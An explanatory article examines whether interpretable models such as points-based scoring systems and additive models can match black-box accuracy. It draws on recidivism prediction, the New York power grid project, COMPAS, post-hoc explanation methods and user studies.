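# Whether Inherently Interpretable Models Can Match Black-Box Accuracy

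## Interpretable models, black boxes and the claimed trade-off

Machine learning fits predictive models to past cases. Some are short enough to print on a card, and a person can check every step from the inputs to the prediction. Others combine hundreds of decision trees or millions of fitted numbers, and nobody can follow them in full. Researchers have argued for at least 25 years about whether readable models must be less accurate. The answer matters most in courts, hospitals and banks, where someone may have to justify a decision to the person it affects.

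An interpretable, or inherently interpretable, model is one whose form is constrained so that a person can follow how it reaches each prediction. A black box is a model that people cannot follow, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps its workings secret. Requiring an interpretable model may reduce accuracy, other things equal. Many authors call this loss the accuracy–interpretability trade-off.

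### One prediction made two ways

Suppose a parole board wants to know whether a prisoner is likely to be arrested again within three years of release. Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, built a five-line score for this question:

| Fact about the prisoner | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +2 |
| Five or more prior arrests | +2 |
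| A prior arrest for a misdemeanor | +1 |
| No prior arrests | −1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The model predicts arrest if the total is above 1. Someone released at 23 with six prior arrests, one of them for a misdemeanor, gets 5 points, so the model predicts arrest. Someone released at 45 with three prior arrests, one of them for a misdemeanor, gets 0, so it predicts no arrest. Anyone can redo the sum by hand, spot a wrong entry, or object that age should not count. A model that adds up a few whole-number points like this is called a scoring system.

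The board could use a tree ensemble instead. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions that ends in a prediction, and an ensemble combines the outputs of many trees. Zeng and colleagues tried random forests, in which the trees vote, and boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects errors left by earlier ones. Their boosted models could contain up to 3,000 trees. Every tree can be inspected, but the reason for one prisoner's prediction is spread across them.

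Both models learned from the same records of 33,796 people who left prison in 15 US states in 1994. This is tabular data, with a row for each person and a column for each named quantity. Unlike single pixels in a photograph, the columns are also meaningful features, inputs that each give a person usable information, such as age at release.

A fair test needs cases that were not used to fit the models. A flexible model can overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in its training data along with the real ones, and it then looks more accurate on those data than it will be on new cases. Zeng and colleagues therefore fitted their models on two-thirds of the prisoners and held out the remaining third for testing.

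They also needed a suitable measure, because accuracy in the narrow sense, the share of predictions that are right, misleads when the outcome is rare. Only 0.7% of the prisoners had a later arrest for fatal violence, so a model that predicts "no" for everyone is 99.3% accurate but identifies none of those arrested. The usual alternative is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen prisoner with a new arrest as higher risk than a randomly chosen prisoner without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) points out that maximizing accuracy does not necessarily maximize AUC, so the two measures can favour different models.

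For arrests of any kind, the random forest and the boosted trees both reached a test AUC of 0.73, and the scoring systems reached 0.72. This comparison slightly favors the card, because the 0.72 comes from 19 scoring systems taken together, each fitted to a different balance between missed arrests and false alarms, and the card is only one of them. It catches 76.6% of the people who go on to be arrested and wrongly flags 44.5% of those who do not. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), Ustun and Rudin fitted a single points table for rearrest within three years and got a mean test AUC of 0.697, about 0.03 below the forest and the boosted trees. The two studies tested their models differently, so this gap is only a rough guide to how much accuracy the board would lose by using the card.

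Whether the same records show a loss of accuracy also depends on which crime someone chooses to predict. For sexual violence, the scoring systems and the boosted trees both scored 0.70. For fatal violence, the boosted trees scored 0.70 again, but the scoring systems fell to 0.62 and the random forest scored 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

Neither model predicts rearrest especially well. The records contain almost nothing about education and nothing about employment history, and Zeng and colleagues suspected that no model could do much better with these records.

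### What a person has to be able to follow

A model can be a black box because it is too complex to understand or because its owner keeps it secret, and these problems have different remedies. Anyone can inspect a published random forest, list its variables and run test cases through it, and still not understand how it works. COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is a black box because its owner keeps the full formula secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued from the product's documentation that COMPAS would count as interpretable if its owner published it. Secrecy does not itself make a model more accurate, so the debate over a trade-off is about complexity.

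"Interpretable" is harder to define. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers routinely called models interpretable without defining the term, and he distinguished three senses in which one can see into a model.

The strictest standard of interpretability is *simulatability*, which requires that a person can take in the entire model at once and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The parole card easily meets it. Whether a model qualifies depends more on its size than its type. Lipton noted that a deep decision tree, or a linear model with many terms, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Trees are hard to classify because a tree can have thousands of branches while any one prediction passes through only a few of them. The benchmark in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) deals with this by capping the depth of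 its ordinary decision trees.

*Decomposability* is a weaker requirement. Each input, parameter and calculation must make sense by itself, even if the whole model is too big to hold in mind. One example is a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, fitted models of this family to criminal records from Florida and Kentucky. A judge can look up the curve for age and see how age affects the predicted risk, although there may be a curve for every feature in the data, too many to add up by hand. Readable parts can still mislead. In Lipton's example of a flu risk model, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

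The third sense, *algorithmic transparency*, concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, even on new data, but they have no such general guarantee for deep networks. The guarantee is useful to an engineer who must retrain a model every month, though it does little to help a prisoner understand why their score was high.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), treated simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency as nested, so that any simulatable model also has the other two properties. That seems too neat, because a person could simulate a model by adding up the points for five inputs labelled only x1 to x5 without knowing what any of them stood for.

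The distinction matters because a more constrained form can lose more accuracy. In Kentucky, where Wang and colleagues had about 250,000 records, the best interpretable models roughly matched the black boxes, coming within 0.4 to 1.5 AUC points (hundredths of AUC) of the best one on every task. A judge reads these models as a set of curves. The point scores were less accurate than the other interpretable models. The score for general reoffending within two years fits on three lines and uses only prior arrests, with one point each for reaching two, three and five.

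No single definition of interpretability is likely to settle how much of a model a person must be able to follow. Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026), in *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*, collected definitions from thirteen works. Some treat interpretability and explainability as synonyms, while others distinguish them. One makes interpretability depend on the reader, so the same model can be interpretable to one person but not another. In Rudin's view, the right constraint depends on the field. When the data is a table of named quantities, a model that uses few of them is easier to follow because people can keep only a handful of items in mind, but using few pixels does not make an image classifier clearer. In other fields, the useful constraint may be that predicted risk never falls as some quantity rises, or that predictions obey known physics. Anyone who reports that interpretability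 reduced accuracy therefore has to say which constraint was responsible.

### Who holds what

The classic statement that accuracy and interpretability conflict comes from Leo Breiman, the statistician who developed random forests. In *Statistical Modeling*, an essay urging statisticians to judge models by how well they predict, Breiman (2001) wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He had seen how useful a readable model could be. In the late 1970s, he showed a group of Colorado judges a large decision tree about court delays. One split picked out a slow district, and he overheard a judge say he had known the people there were dragging their feet. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He advised pursuing accuracy first and then trying to understand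 the model.

Breiman's evidence for his rule was a comparison of single trees with forests on ten data sets. The forest had a lower test error on all ten, though the margins varied widely. It cut the error from 17.1% to 6.2% on images of handwritten digits, and from 25.3% to 24.2% on a diabetes table with eight variables. This comparison supports his rule much better for the digits than for the diabetes patients.

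The best-known chart of the trade-off has no data behind it. In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited bids for a programme on explainable AI. The announcement, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), asserted an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. A day later the programme's manager showed bidders the chart, in Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016). It plotted families of methods by accuracy and explainability, with accuracy falling as explainability rose. Neither axis had a scale, and the slide was labelled "notional". A later DARPA presentation, Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, included a version of the chart with the same label. DARPA drew the chart to show what it hoped to change, since the programme aimed to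 make models more explainable while keeping their performance high.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a co-author of the parole study, is the most prominent opponent of this picture. She objected to its missing data and to the comparison it invites between a tree-fitting method from 1984 and a modern deep network. Her own claim is narrower than its reputation suggests. She called it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off, mainly because she found that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well on properly prepared, structured data with meaningful features. (Her case against explaining black boxes after the fact is a separate argument.) She added that readability can raise accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set, and the larger gains came when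 people could read the results, find faults in the data and fix them.

This disagreement dates back to Breiman's essay. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recalls a published comment on the essay by Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac. Hoadley reported that an interpretable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. Breiman replied that the scorecard was an exception. Rudin thinks such results are typical of noisy data, where many different models do about equally well and some of them are likely to be simple. She also thinks Breiman judged all decision trees by one early method of growing them, which used shortcuts because computers of the time could not search for the best small tree.

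A middle view is that the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model depends on the task. Zeng and colleagues took this view in 2015, when criminologists were having the same argument. Richard Berk and Justin Bleich held that sophisticated methods brought substantial gains in predicting crime, while Nikolaj Tollenaar and Peter van der Heijden saw no real advantage over traditional statistics. Zeng and colleagues answered that the advantage depends on how people will use the prediction, because a judge passing sentence needs few false alarms and an official screening for risk needs few misses. Their results, with a tie on one crime and a gap of 0.08 on another, fit this view better than either of the others, as do the Kentucky results. Both studies come from Rudin's circle, which has an interest in interpretable models doing well, so the gaps they report in favour of black boxes are more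 believable.

The current dispute is mostly about tabular data, such as criminal records, loan applications and patient charts. The gaps in accuracy there are often small enough that the choice of data, measure and competing model can decide which model appears better. The dispute also covers some medical images, particularly where doctors can already name the signs they look for. It does not extend to open-ended language or general image recognition, where large neural networks are far more accurate than any model a person could follow from end to end. Rudin herself grants that complex networks dominate both fields, and attributes this to the kind of problem. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, whereas two prisoners with identical records may go on to lead quite different lives.

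## Setting up a fair comparison of accuracy

When two models differ by only a point or two, any choice in the setup of the test can decide which one comes out ahead. Whoever runs the test has to choose a measure, hold back test cases, tune both models, pick strong models to compare and limit the size of the interpretable one. It is best to settle these choices before seeing any results.

### The measure and the test cases

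The performance measure should follow from the decision the model will inform. Suppose a power company wants to know which cables will fail, and a missed failure costs five times as much as a needless inspection. Model A misses 100 failures and raises 200 false alarms, while model B misses 130 and raises 100. Model B is more accurate, with 230 errors against 300, but model A is the better choice because its errors cost as much as 700 needless inspections, compared with 750 for model B.

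AUC helps when staff can act on only some cases and need them ranked by risk. But it counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, and an inspector who has time to open only a tenth of a city's manholes cares mostly about the top of the list. Rudin, Ertekin and colleagues (2014) ranked manholes by their risk of fires and explosions in *Analytics for Power Grid Distribution Reliability in New York City*, so they used a training method that concentrates on the top of the ranking and reported how many serious events fell in the highest-ranked tenth.

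Sometimes the size of the predicted risk matters as well as the order. A model is well calibrated if about 20% of the cases to which it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the outcome. AUC does not measure calibration. Halving every predicted risk leaves the order, and so the AUC, unchanged, but a bank that set its interest rates by the halved risks would lose money. Rudin, Waltz and colleagues found in *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* that a ranking of the city's main cables was not enough for planning replacements. Managers wanted to know how many days of reliable service each repair would add, so the team also estimated the average time between failures.

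Most methods have settings to adjust, and adjusting them by looking at test scores fits the model to the test. The usual remedy is to split the data three ways, with one part for fitting, one for choosing settings (the validation set) and one for the final score. The benchmark in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* used half of each data set for fitting and a quarter for each of the other two parts, and repeated this over four different splits.

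A model that will predict the future should be trained on earlier data and tested on later data. To rank equipment for 2010, the New York team fitted a model to failures in 2009 using only what the company knew before that year, then updated the inputs to the end of 2009. Wrong timestamps can undermine this split, so a score that looks too good is a reason to check them. Some of the team's models made perfect predictions because muddled time zones and data-entry dates made the consequences of a power failure appear to come before it.

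### Tuning, rivals and size

Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, warn that differences in tuning can outweigh the small differences between algorithms. They also think better tuning is often an easier way to improve accuracy than a new algorithm. The interpretable and black-box models in a comparison therefore need similar amounts of tuning. The *Microscope* benchmark limited each method's tuning to 50 combinations of settings within 6,000 seconds on a single processor core.

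An equal budget hurts slow methods more than fast ones. The time limit in that benchmark constrained symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, and the paper concedes that longer searches might have helped a little. A large neural network confined to one processor core would also be at a disadvantage. It is worth checking whether a model was still improving when its time ran out.

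The comparison should also use the strongest available models on each side. For tabular data, the black-box side should normally include boosted trees, which Rudin and Carlson consider the most reliable method for getting good results without much tuning. The interpretable side should include a modern additive model and a small tree from a method that searches over whole trees. Older tree methods are greedy, meaning they choose the best first question, then the best next one, and never go back. Researchers should use the validation set to choose which model represents each side. If they instead try nine interpretable models on the test set and compare the best score with that of a single black box, the comparison favors the interpretable side, which had nine chances to get a high score by luck.

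The interpretable model also needs a size limit, or it can gain accuracy by growing too large to read. The *Microscope* benchmark capped its ordinary decision trees at six levels of questions, which still allows 64 endpoints. That is a generous limit by the standard Rudin cites from psychology, that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two.

No common unit of size covers every type of model. The benchmark measured size by the number of nodes in trees and the number of non-zero weights in linear models, with no conversion between them. The people who will read the model are better placed to set a size limit. Analysts can then fit the model at several sizes. If accuracy levels off before the limit, the limit does not reduce it. Otherwise, any further gain from a larger model counts as part of the accuracy lost to interpretability.

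### Chance, difference and equality

Suppose a black box is right on 670 of 1,000 test cases and an interpretable model is right on 660 of the same cases. The totals alone hide how often the two models disagree:

| | Interpretable model right | Interpretable model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Black box right** | 615 | 55 |
| **Black box wrong** | 45 | 285 |

On 900 cases the models are both right or both wrong, and those cases cannot show which is better. The evidence is in the other 100, which split 55 to 45. If the models were equally accurate, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. The test statistic, z, is the difference between the two counts divided by the square root of their sum:

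z = (55 − 45) / √(55 + 45) = 10 / 10 = 1.0

Coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time, so the gap could easily be chance. With 10,000 cases and the same proportions, the split would be 550 to 450 and z would be 100/√1,000, or about 3.2. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than 0.2% of the time.

This is McNemar's test, a paired test because both models are scored on the same cases. An analyst who treated the two scores as if they came from separate groups of 10,000 people would get a z of only about 1.5 and miss a real gap. The test treats the two fitted models as fixed, so it doesn't account for chance in which records went into training. Refitting both models on several different splits shows how much that chance affects the result.

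A result of "no significant difference" does not show that two models are equally accurate. In the 1,000-case test, the 95% confidence interval for the black box's advantage runs from about −1 to +3 percentage points, so the models might be equally good, or the black box might be three points better. A small enough test will fail to detect a difference between almost any two models.

To claim that two models are equally accurate, the analyst needs an equivalence margin, the largest difference that users would be willing to ignore. Suppose users choose two points, or 20 decisions in every 1,000. The claim then holds only if the whole confidence interval lies between −2 and +2. The 1,000-case test fails because its interval reaches +3. With 10,000 cases, the interval is about 0.4 to 1.6, so the models count as equivalent even though the black box is better by a statistically significant amount.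 With a one-point margin, the same result would not support the claim. Users have to set the margin before anyone sees the interval, since otherwise they could choose one just wide enough to contain it.

The same caution applies to studies that rank methods across many data sets. Their charts often use a bracket to join methods whose results did not differ significantly, and readers may take the bracket to mean that the methods are equally good.

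### How comparisons mislead

Faulty comparisons can favor either side.

| Fault | Which side it helps | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An old greedy tree against a modern network | Black box | The gap includes decades of progress in fitting methods |
| A black box left on its default settings | Interpretable model | The black box scores below what it could reach |
| An "interpretable" model with hundreds of terms | Interpretable model | Its accuracy comes from complexity that readers cannot follow |
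| A "simple" model made by deleting parts of a complex one | Black box | A method designed for small models would probably do better |
| Easy benchmarks | Whoever claims a tie | Every model scores close to the maximum |
| Tests only on data like the training data | Either | The ranking may change when conditions do |

Many comparisons appear in papers that introduce a new method, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* warns that this can bias the results towards that method, especially when the data sets are few and hand-picked. The study therefore drew on a large public repository and left out synthetic data sets, many of which come from exact physics equations and would give an advantage to any method that searches for formulas. It also checked whether the benchmark was too easy by measuring the gap between the best and worst model on each data set. The gap was wide when the models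 predicted quantities and narrower when they predicted yes or no. The study tested only interpretable models, so it is useful as a guide to running a comparison, but its results don't show how far these models trail black boxes.

Its tests under changed conditions are also worth copying. For yes-or-no outcomes, the researchers changed the share of positive cases in the test data by up to a factor of two. For quantities, they withheld a quarter of the range from training, which is like fitting a model of house prices without the most expensive quarter of houses and then using it to price them. Conditions can also change quickly in practice. Failure patterns in New York's main cables shifted so fast that the team modeling them refitted its model every four hours.

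### The New York power grid and the case against fixed data

The discussion so far assumes that both models get the same finished data set, which Rudin thinks is the wrong test. In practice, analysts fit a model, study the results, correct the data and fit again. Rudin thinks interpretability can raise accuracy because an interpretable model may help analysts find more faults in the data.

Her main example is the grid project, on which Columbia University and the power company Con Edison began working together in 2004. Dispatchers had written "service box" in at least 38 ways in the records, and the team could match only about half of the cable records to manholes. The team raised this to about three-quarters by correcting spellings and area codes, and by choosing the nearest manhole when a cable's other end was uncertain. About 5% of the matched cables then turned out to be impossibly long,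 which helped the team find more mistakes.

Some faults were subtler. Crews often added neutral cables, which normally carry no current, when they repaired a manhole after a serious event. The company's cable records showed only the recent state of the grid, so a high share of neutral cables was a sign of a past event, but not necessarily of a future one. An engineer who sees a large weight on neutral cables can spot this problem immediately, but would find it much harder to notice in a large ensemble.

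Rudin credits repairs like these with larger gains than the choice of algorithm, which made a difference of at most 1%. In the project's own paper, Rudin and colleagues similarly wrote that any reasonable algorithm would do well with well-built inputs, and that none would produce a useful model from bad ones. In a blind test of the final rankings on 27,212 manholes in the Bronx, the top tenth of the list included 8 of the 18 that had a serious event in 2009, while a random tenth would have included about two.

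The case that readability improves accuracy is weaker than the case that clean data does. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin recalled that her first attempt, with a black box, was "a disaster" and recommended repairs that made no sense. After she switched to simple models, the engineers could help correct both the models and the data, and accuracy rose well above that of the black boxes. But by her account, only the simple models had the repaired data. If algorithms differ by at most 1% on the same data, a black box fitted to the repaired records would probably have done about as well. Readability may have helped the team repair the data without being necessary in the final model.

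Much of the repair work did not depend on a readable model either, since people can notice 38 spellings or an impossibly long cable without one. The team also looked for errors by investigating the manholes at the top of the list, which is possible with any model that produces a ranking. Its most useful tool for this was a "report card" that gathered a manhole's past events, inspections and cables on one page. Most of that page would be the same whichever algorithm produced the ranking.

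Parts of the system were also complex. Rudin and colleagues used a support vector machine, a method that finds a boundary between classes, to sort the dispatchers' notes into serious events, possible warning signs and irrelevant entries. It used about 5,000 to 7,000 variables in Manhattan and up to 15,000 in Brooklyn, too many for a person to follow. Its output defined the "serious events" that the manhole model learned to predict. The manhole model was a weighted sum, but the team had developed hundreds of inputs for it. Engineers could question a single weight, though they could hardly have kept the whole model in mind.

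All these accounts come from Rudin or her collaborators, and none shows how much of the gain came from reading the models and how much from cleaning the data. A direct test would give two teams the same raw records, amount of time and access to engineers. One team would work with interpretable models, and the other with black boxes and the best available tools for inspecting them. Both would then predict events that had not yet happened.

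## Choosing between an interpretable model and an explained black box

An organization that wants a black box's accuracy but must also give people reasons for its decisions can train the black box first and explain it afterwards. Rudin thinks this is a mistake when the stakes are high, and her objection would matter even if the black box were slightly more accurate.

### How post-hoc explanations work

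A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model, produced by a separate method. For example, if a tree ensemble gives a 23-year-old prisoner with six prior arrests a 70% risk of rearrest and the prisoner asks why, a separate method would produce the answer.

One popular tool, LIME, generates many slightly altered copies of the prisoner's record and collects the ensemble's prediction for each. It then fits a small linear model to those predictions, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the real record. The linear model is called a surrogate, which is a simple model fitted to a black box's outputs to describe it. This surrogate is local because it describes the ensemble only for cases close to this one.

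SHAP, another common tool, divides the prediction among the features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff. Suppose the ensemble predicts 30% on average, 40% given only the prisoner's age, 50% given only the arrests, and 70% given both. Age adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its share is the average of the two, 15. The arrests get 25 by the same method. The shares add up to 40, the gap between the average prediction and this prisoner's. With many features there are too many orders to try, so the software often approximates the shares.

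For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which shades each pixel by how much it matters to the network's output. The simplest kind measures this by the gradient, which is how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if they had $1,000 less debt.

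### The fidelity argument

Rudin first argues that if an explanation matched the black box in every case, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. (Some organizations do deploy the simple copy instead of the original.) If it does not always match, it is wrong about some cases, and readers do not know which. For example, an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong a tenth of the time, so she concludes that nobody can trust the explanations or, therefore, the black box.

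A surrogate model's fidelity is the share of cases on which it agrees with the black box. Even 90% fidelity can be less informative than it sounds. If a black box flags 100 people out of 1,000, a surrogate that flags nobody has 90% fidelity but explains none of the flags.

Still, this argument is too quick, because anyone with access to both models can compare their outputs on the same case. If the black box rejects an applicant whom the surrogate would accept, the bank can see the mismatch and discard that explanation. An explanation can also be wrong when the outputs agree, because the two models may have reached the same answer from different features. Rudin makes this stronger point too. For example, a surrogate could reproduce a rearrest model's predictions by using race, even though the model itself uses only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Fidelity measures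 only whether the outputs match, so it cannot detect this error.

A bad explanation of a black box undermines trust in the model only for people whose trust depended on the explanation. A bank's risk department mostly doesn't rely on explanations, because it can measure how often the model is right on held-out loans. A rejected applicant who suspects a mistake does rely on the explanation, since the model's average accuracy doesn't show whether it was right in a particular case.

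The dilemma also applies best to explanations that try to imitate the whole model, which a counterfactual does not. The bank can enter the lower debt, run the model and confirm that the decision changes, so a counterfactual can be exactly true without being a substitute for the model. Rudin instead objects to counterfactuals because several different changes might reverse the same decision, such as cutting debt and saving more, or finding a job that pays $500 more a week. The applicant needs the easiest one, but the bank does not know which that is, and the answer may change once the applicant starts trying. With a published points card, applicants could work out all the options and choose for themselves.

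Her simplest remedy is to call most of these outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends", which would let analysts keep using the tools without claiming to explain how the model reached its predictions.

### ProPublica's model of COMPAS

Rudin's main example of a misleading surrogate comes from the news organization ProPublica, which in 2016 accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants in Broward County, Florida. Part of the evidence, published in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. It used data on 6,172 defendants to predict whether COMPAS would rate a defendant above "low" risk, based on race, sex, age, prior offenses, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended.

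The regression predicts about an 18% chance of a higher score for a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offenses and does not reoffend. For an otherwise identical Black man, the chance is about 26%. That is 45% higher, which matches ProPublica's claim that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score after adjusting for the other factors.

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) thought age might account for much of this. They plotted COMPAS scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age. People with no criminal history should sit on that lower edge, so its shape should show the effect of age alone. COMPAS's documentation describes a straight line, but the edge was bent. On the raw violence score, it fell by about 0.2 a year up to age 22, then by 0.07 a year until about 35, and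 more slowly after that. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, their later reply to critics, suggests that the real formula may transform age in an unpublished way before using it. Black defendants in the county tended to be younger than white ones, so a regression that handles age badly can attribute an effect of age to race.

The researchers then subtracted their age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. Including race hardly improved the predictions. For the general score, boosted trees had a typical error of 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it. The researchers concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once age and criminal history are taken into account.

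The evidence better supports the more modest conclusion that nobody outside the company can tell. None of their models predicted the remaining part of the score well. They also lacked all 22 questionnaire items on education, work and drug use. Some of those items, such as how hard the person finds it to get a job above minimum wage, could stand in for race. Their reconstruction is an outside account of a black box, and they acknowledge that only the black box's designers could verify it.

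They were also a little unfair to ProPublica. They criticized it for using a linear term for age, but its regression had sorted people into three age bands. The bands are still crude, since one of them groups together everyone under 25, where the violence score falls most steeply with age. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica said it aimed to find a relationship between race and high scores after controlling for other factors, which is a weaker claim than saying the formula uses race.

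ProPublica did not need a surrogate model for its best-known finding. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants above low risk. Rudin and her co-authors reply that these rates don't account for age or criminal history, and that a model using age alone would look just as unfair by that measure. If people could see the COMPAS formula, they might still disagree about whether it is fair, but they could settle in minutes how it uses age.

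### Mistakes on the form

Rudin also uses COMPAS to argue that complicated models make clerical errors more likely. She counts more than 130 inputs. If each of 130 inputs has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130).

COMPAS's owner, equivant, disputes this count in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, saying that most of the questionnaire's 137 items concern people's needs and do not enter the risk score. The breakdown that Rudin and colleagues took from the documentation implies about 28 items for each score, including two ages. At the same 1% error rate, about 25% of scores (1 − 0.99^28) would use at least one wrong entry, compared with about 3% for the parole card, which needs only three facts.

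This is an argument for using few inputs, whatever the type of model. A random forest restricted to the same three facts would also have an error on 3% of its forms. But when a model has few inputs, each mistake can do more damage. Rudin and her co-authors describe a California defendant with a long record who went free before trial because someone had mistyped his history into a very simple scoring system, and who then killed a bystander.

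An open model helps most after a mistake has been made. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, noticed an error on his COMPAS form only after he had been denied parole. He could not show that it had affected his score, because the formula was secret. With a points card, he could have recalculated the score himself, whereas a surrogate model would have given him an estimate of the error's effect that could still be disputed.

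### Whether saliency maps depend on the network

A saliency map can look convincing even if it doesn't depend on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and compared each new map with the original. A map that reflects what the network learned should change as the learned weights are replaced.

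Plain gradient maps changed when layers of the network were randomized, and so did maps from GradCAM, which takes the gradient at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, did not change however much of the network was random. Two other popular methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, fell in between. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, so someone judging by eye could easily have missed that the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

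In another test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorized over 95% of them. Such networks can only guess on new images, yet guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the network's answer. The method's maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained model.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much this proves, because the results depend on the task. In its experiments, each image contained more than one object, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the randomization test, giving a visibly different map for a random network. A later review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), still repeats the original verdict against guided backpropagation. Researchers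 also still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image model and reports that the maps change greatly when the weights are random.

Passing the test shows only that a saliency map depends in some way on the model's weights. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for a photograph of a husky. A viewer can see from either map which part of the picture matters, but not why the model's answer is a dog.

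### What people do with a model they can read

Interpretable models can also be judged by whether people make better decisions with them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight. Some people saw its weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The apartments and the predictions were the same for everyone who had a model.

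People who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people given the eight-feature model, whose workings were hidden, followed theirs, even though most would have done better to accept the model's prediction.

The most surprising result concerned an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical US levels. The researchers suspected that seeing so many numbers had distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the third experiment, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth,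 it reappeared among people who got no warning but was not significant among those who read a message pointing out the unusual layout.

That finding suggests an easy fix would be to warn users about unusual cases and ask for their own judgment first. It is weaker evidence about the choice between an interpretable model and an explained black box, because the hidden models came with no explanations.

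In 2022, *It's Just Not That Simple*, by Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, directly compared interpretable models with black boxes by surveying 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. The education group saw models that predicted which students would fail, and the real estate group saw models that predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000. Each person worked with one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box, with or without SHAP explanations. They tried to anticipate the model's output for one student or house, and then to name the feature that mattered most to the model overall.

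Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes on either task. People in both groups rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Many people who saw a decision tree assumed that the question at the top was the most important feature, although the instructions contradicted this. The researchers concluded that users can understand what a model does without understanding how it works, much as people can operate a television.

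The design favored the black boxes in one respect. Everyone saw a ranking of the features by overall importance, so even people whose black box had no SHAP explanation were given the answer to the second task. The researchers also admit that this task confused people, because they saw one case and then had to answer a question about the whole model. Here too, there may be a difference even though the study found no significant one.

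On the housing data, the best black box beat the best interpretable model by 7 percentage points, measured by the share of the top quarter of flagged houses that really were expensive. But that black box was a boosted-tree model that participants never saw. The random forest they worked with scored 78%, the same as the decision tree.

Both studies are evidence against the assumption that a readable model automatically helps its users. But neither study involved finding a fault in the model's design or contesting a decision, the uses Rudin cares about most.

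### The case for explaining black boxes anyway

An explanation that is sometimes wrong can still help an engineer. Rudin cites a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine, not the condition of the patient's lungs. She grants that even an explained black box would have exposed this. If a saliency map highlights the word, an engineer can cover it and run the network again, so a false lead wastes little time. But a map that shows nothing odd doesn't prove the network is sound. Rudin adds that a team with a black box and a surrogate has two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

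Another reply is that results matter more than understanding. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown the drugs help, and a hospital could treat a well-tested black box the same way. Checking outputs catches serious failures. During the California wildfires of 2018, a secret model that Google used rated dangerously polluted air as good. People could tell it was wrong because other models disagreed and there was ash on their cars.

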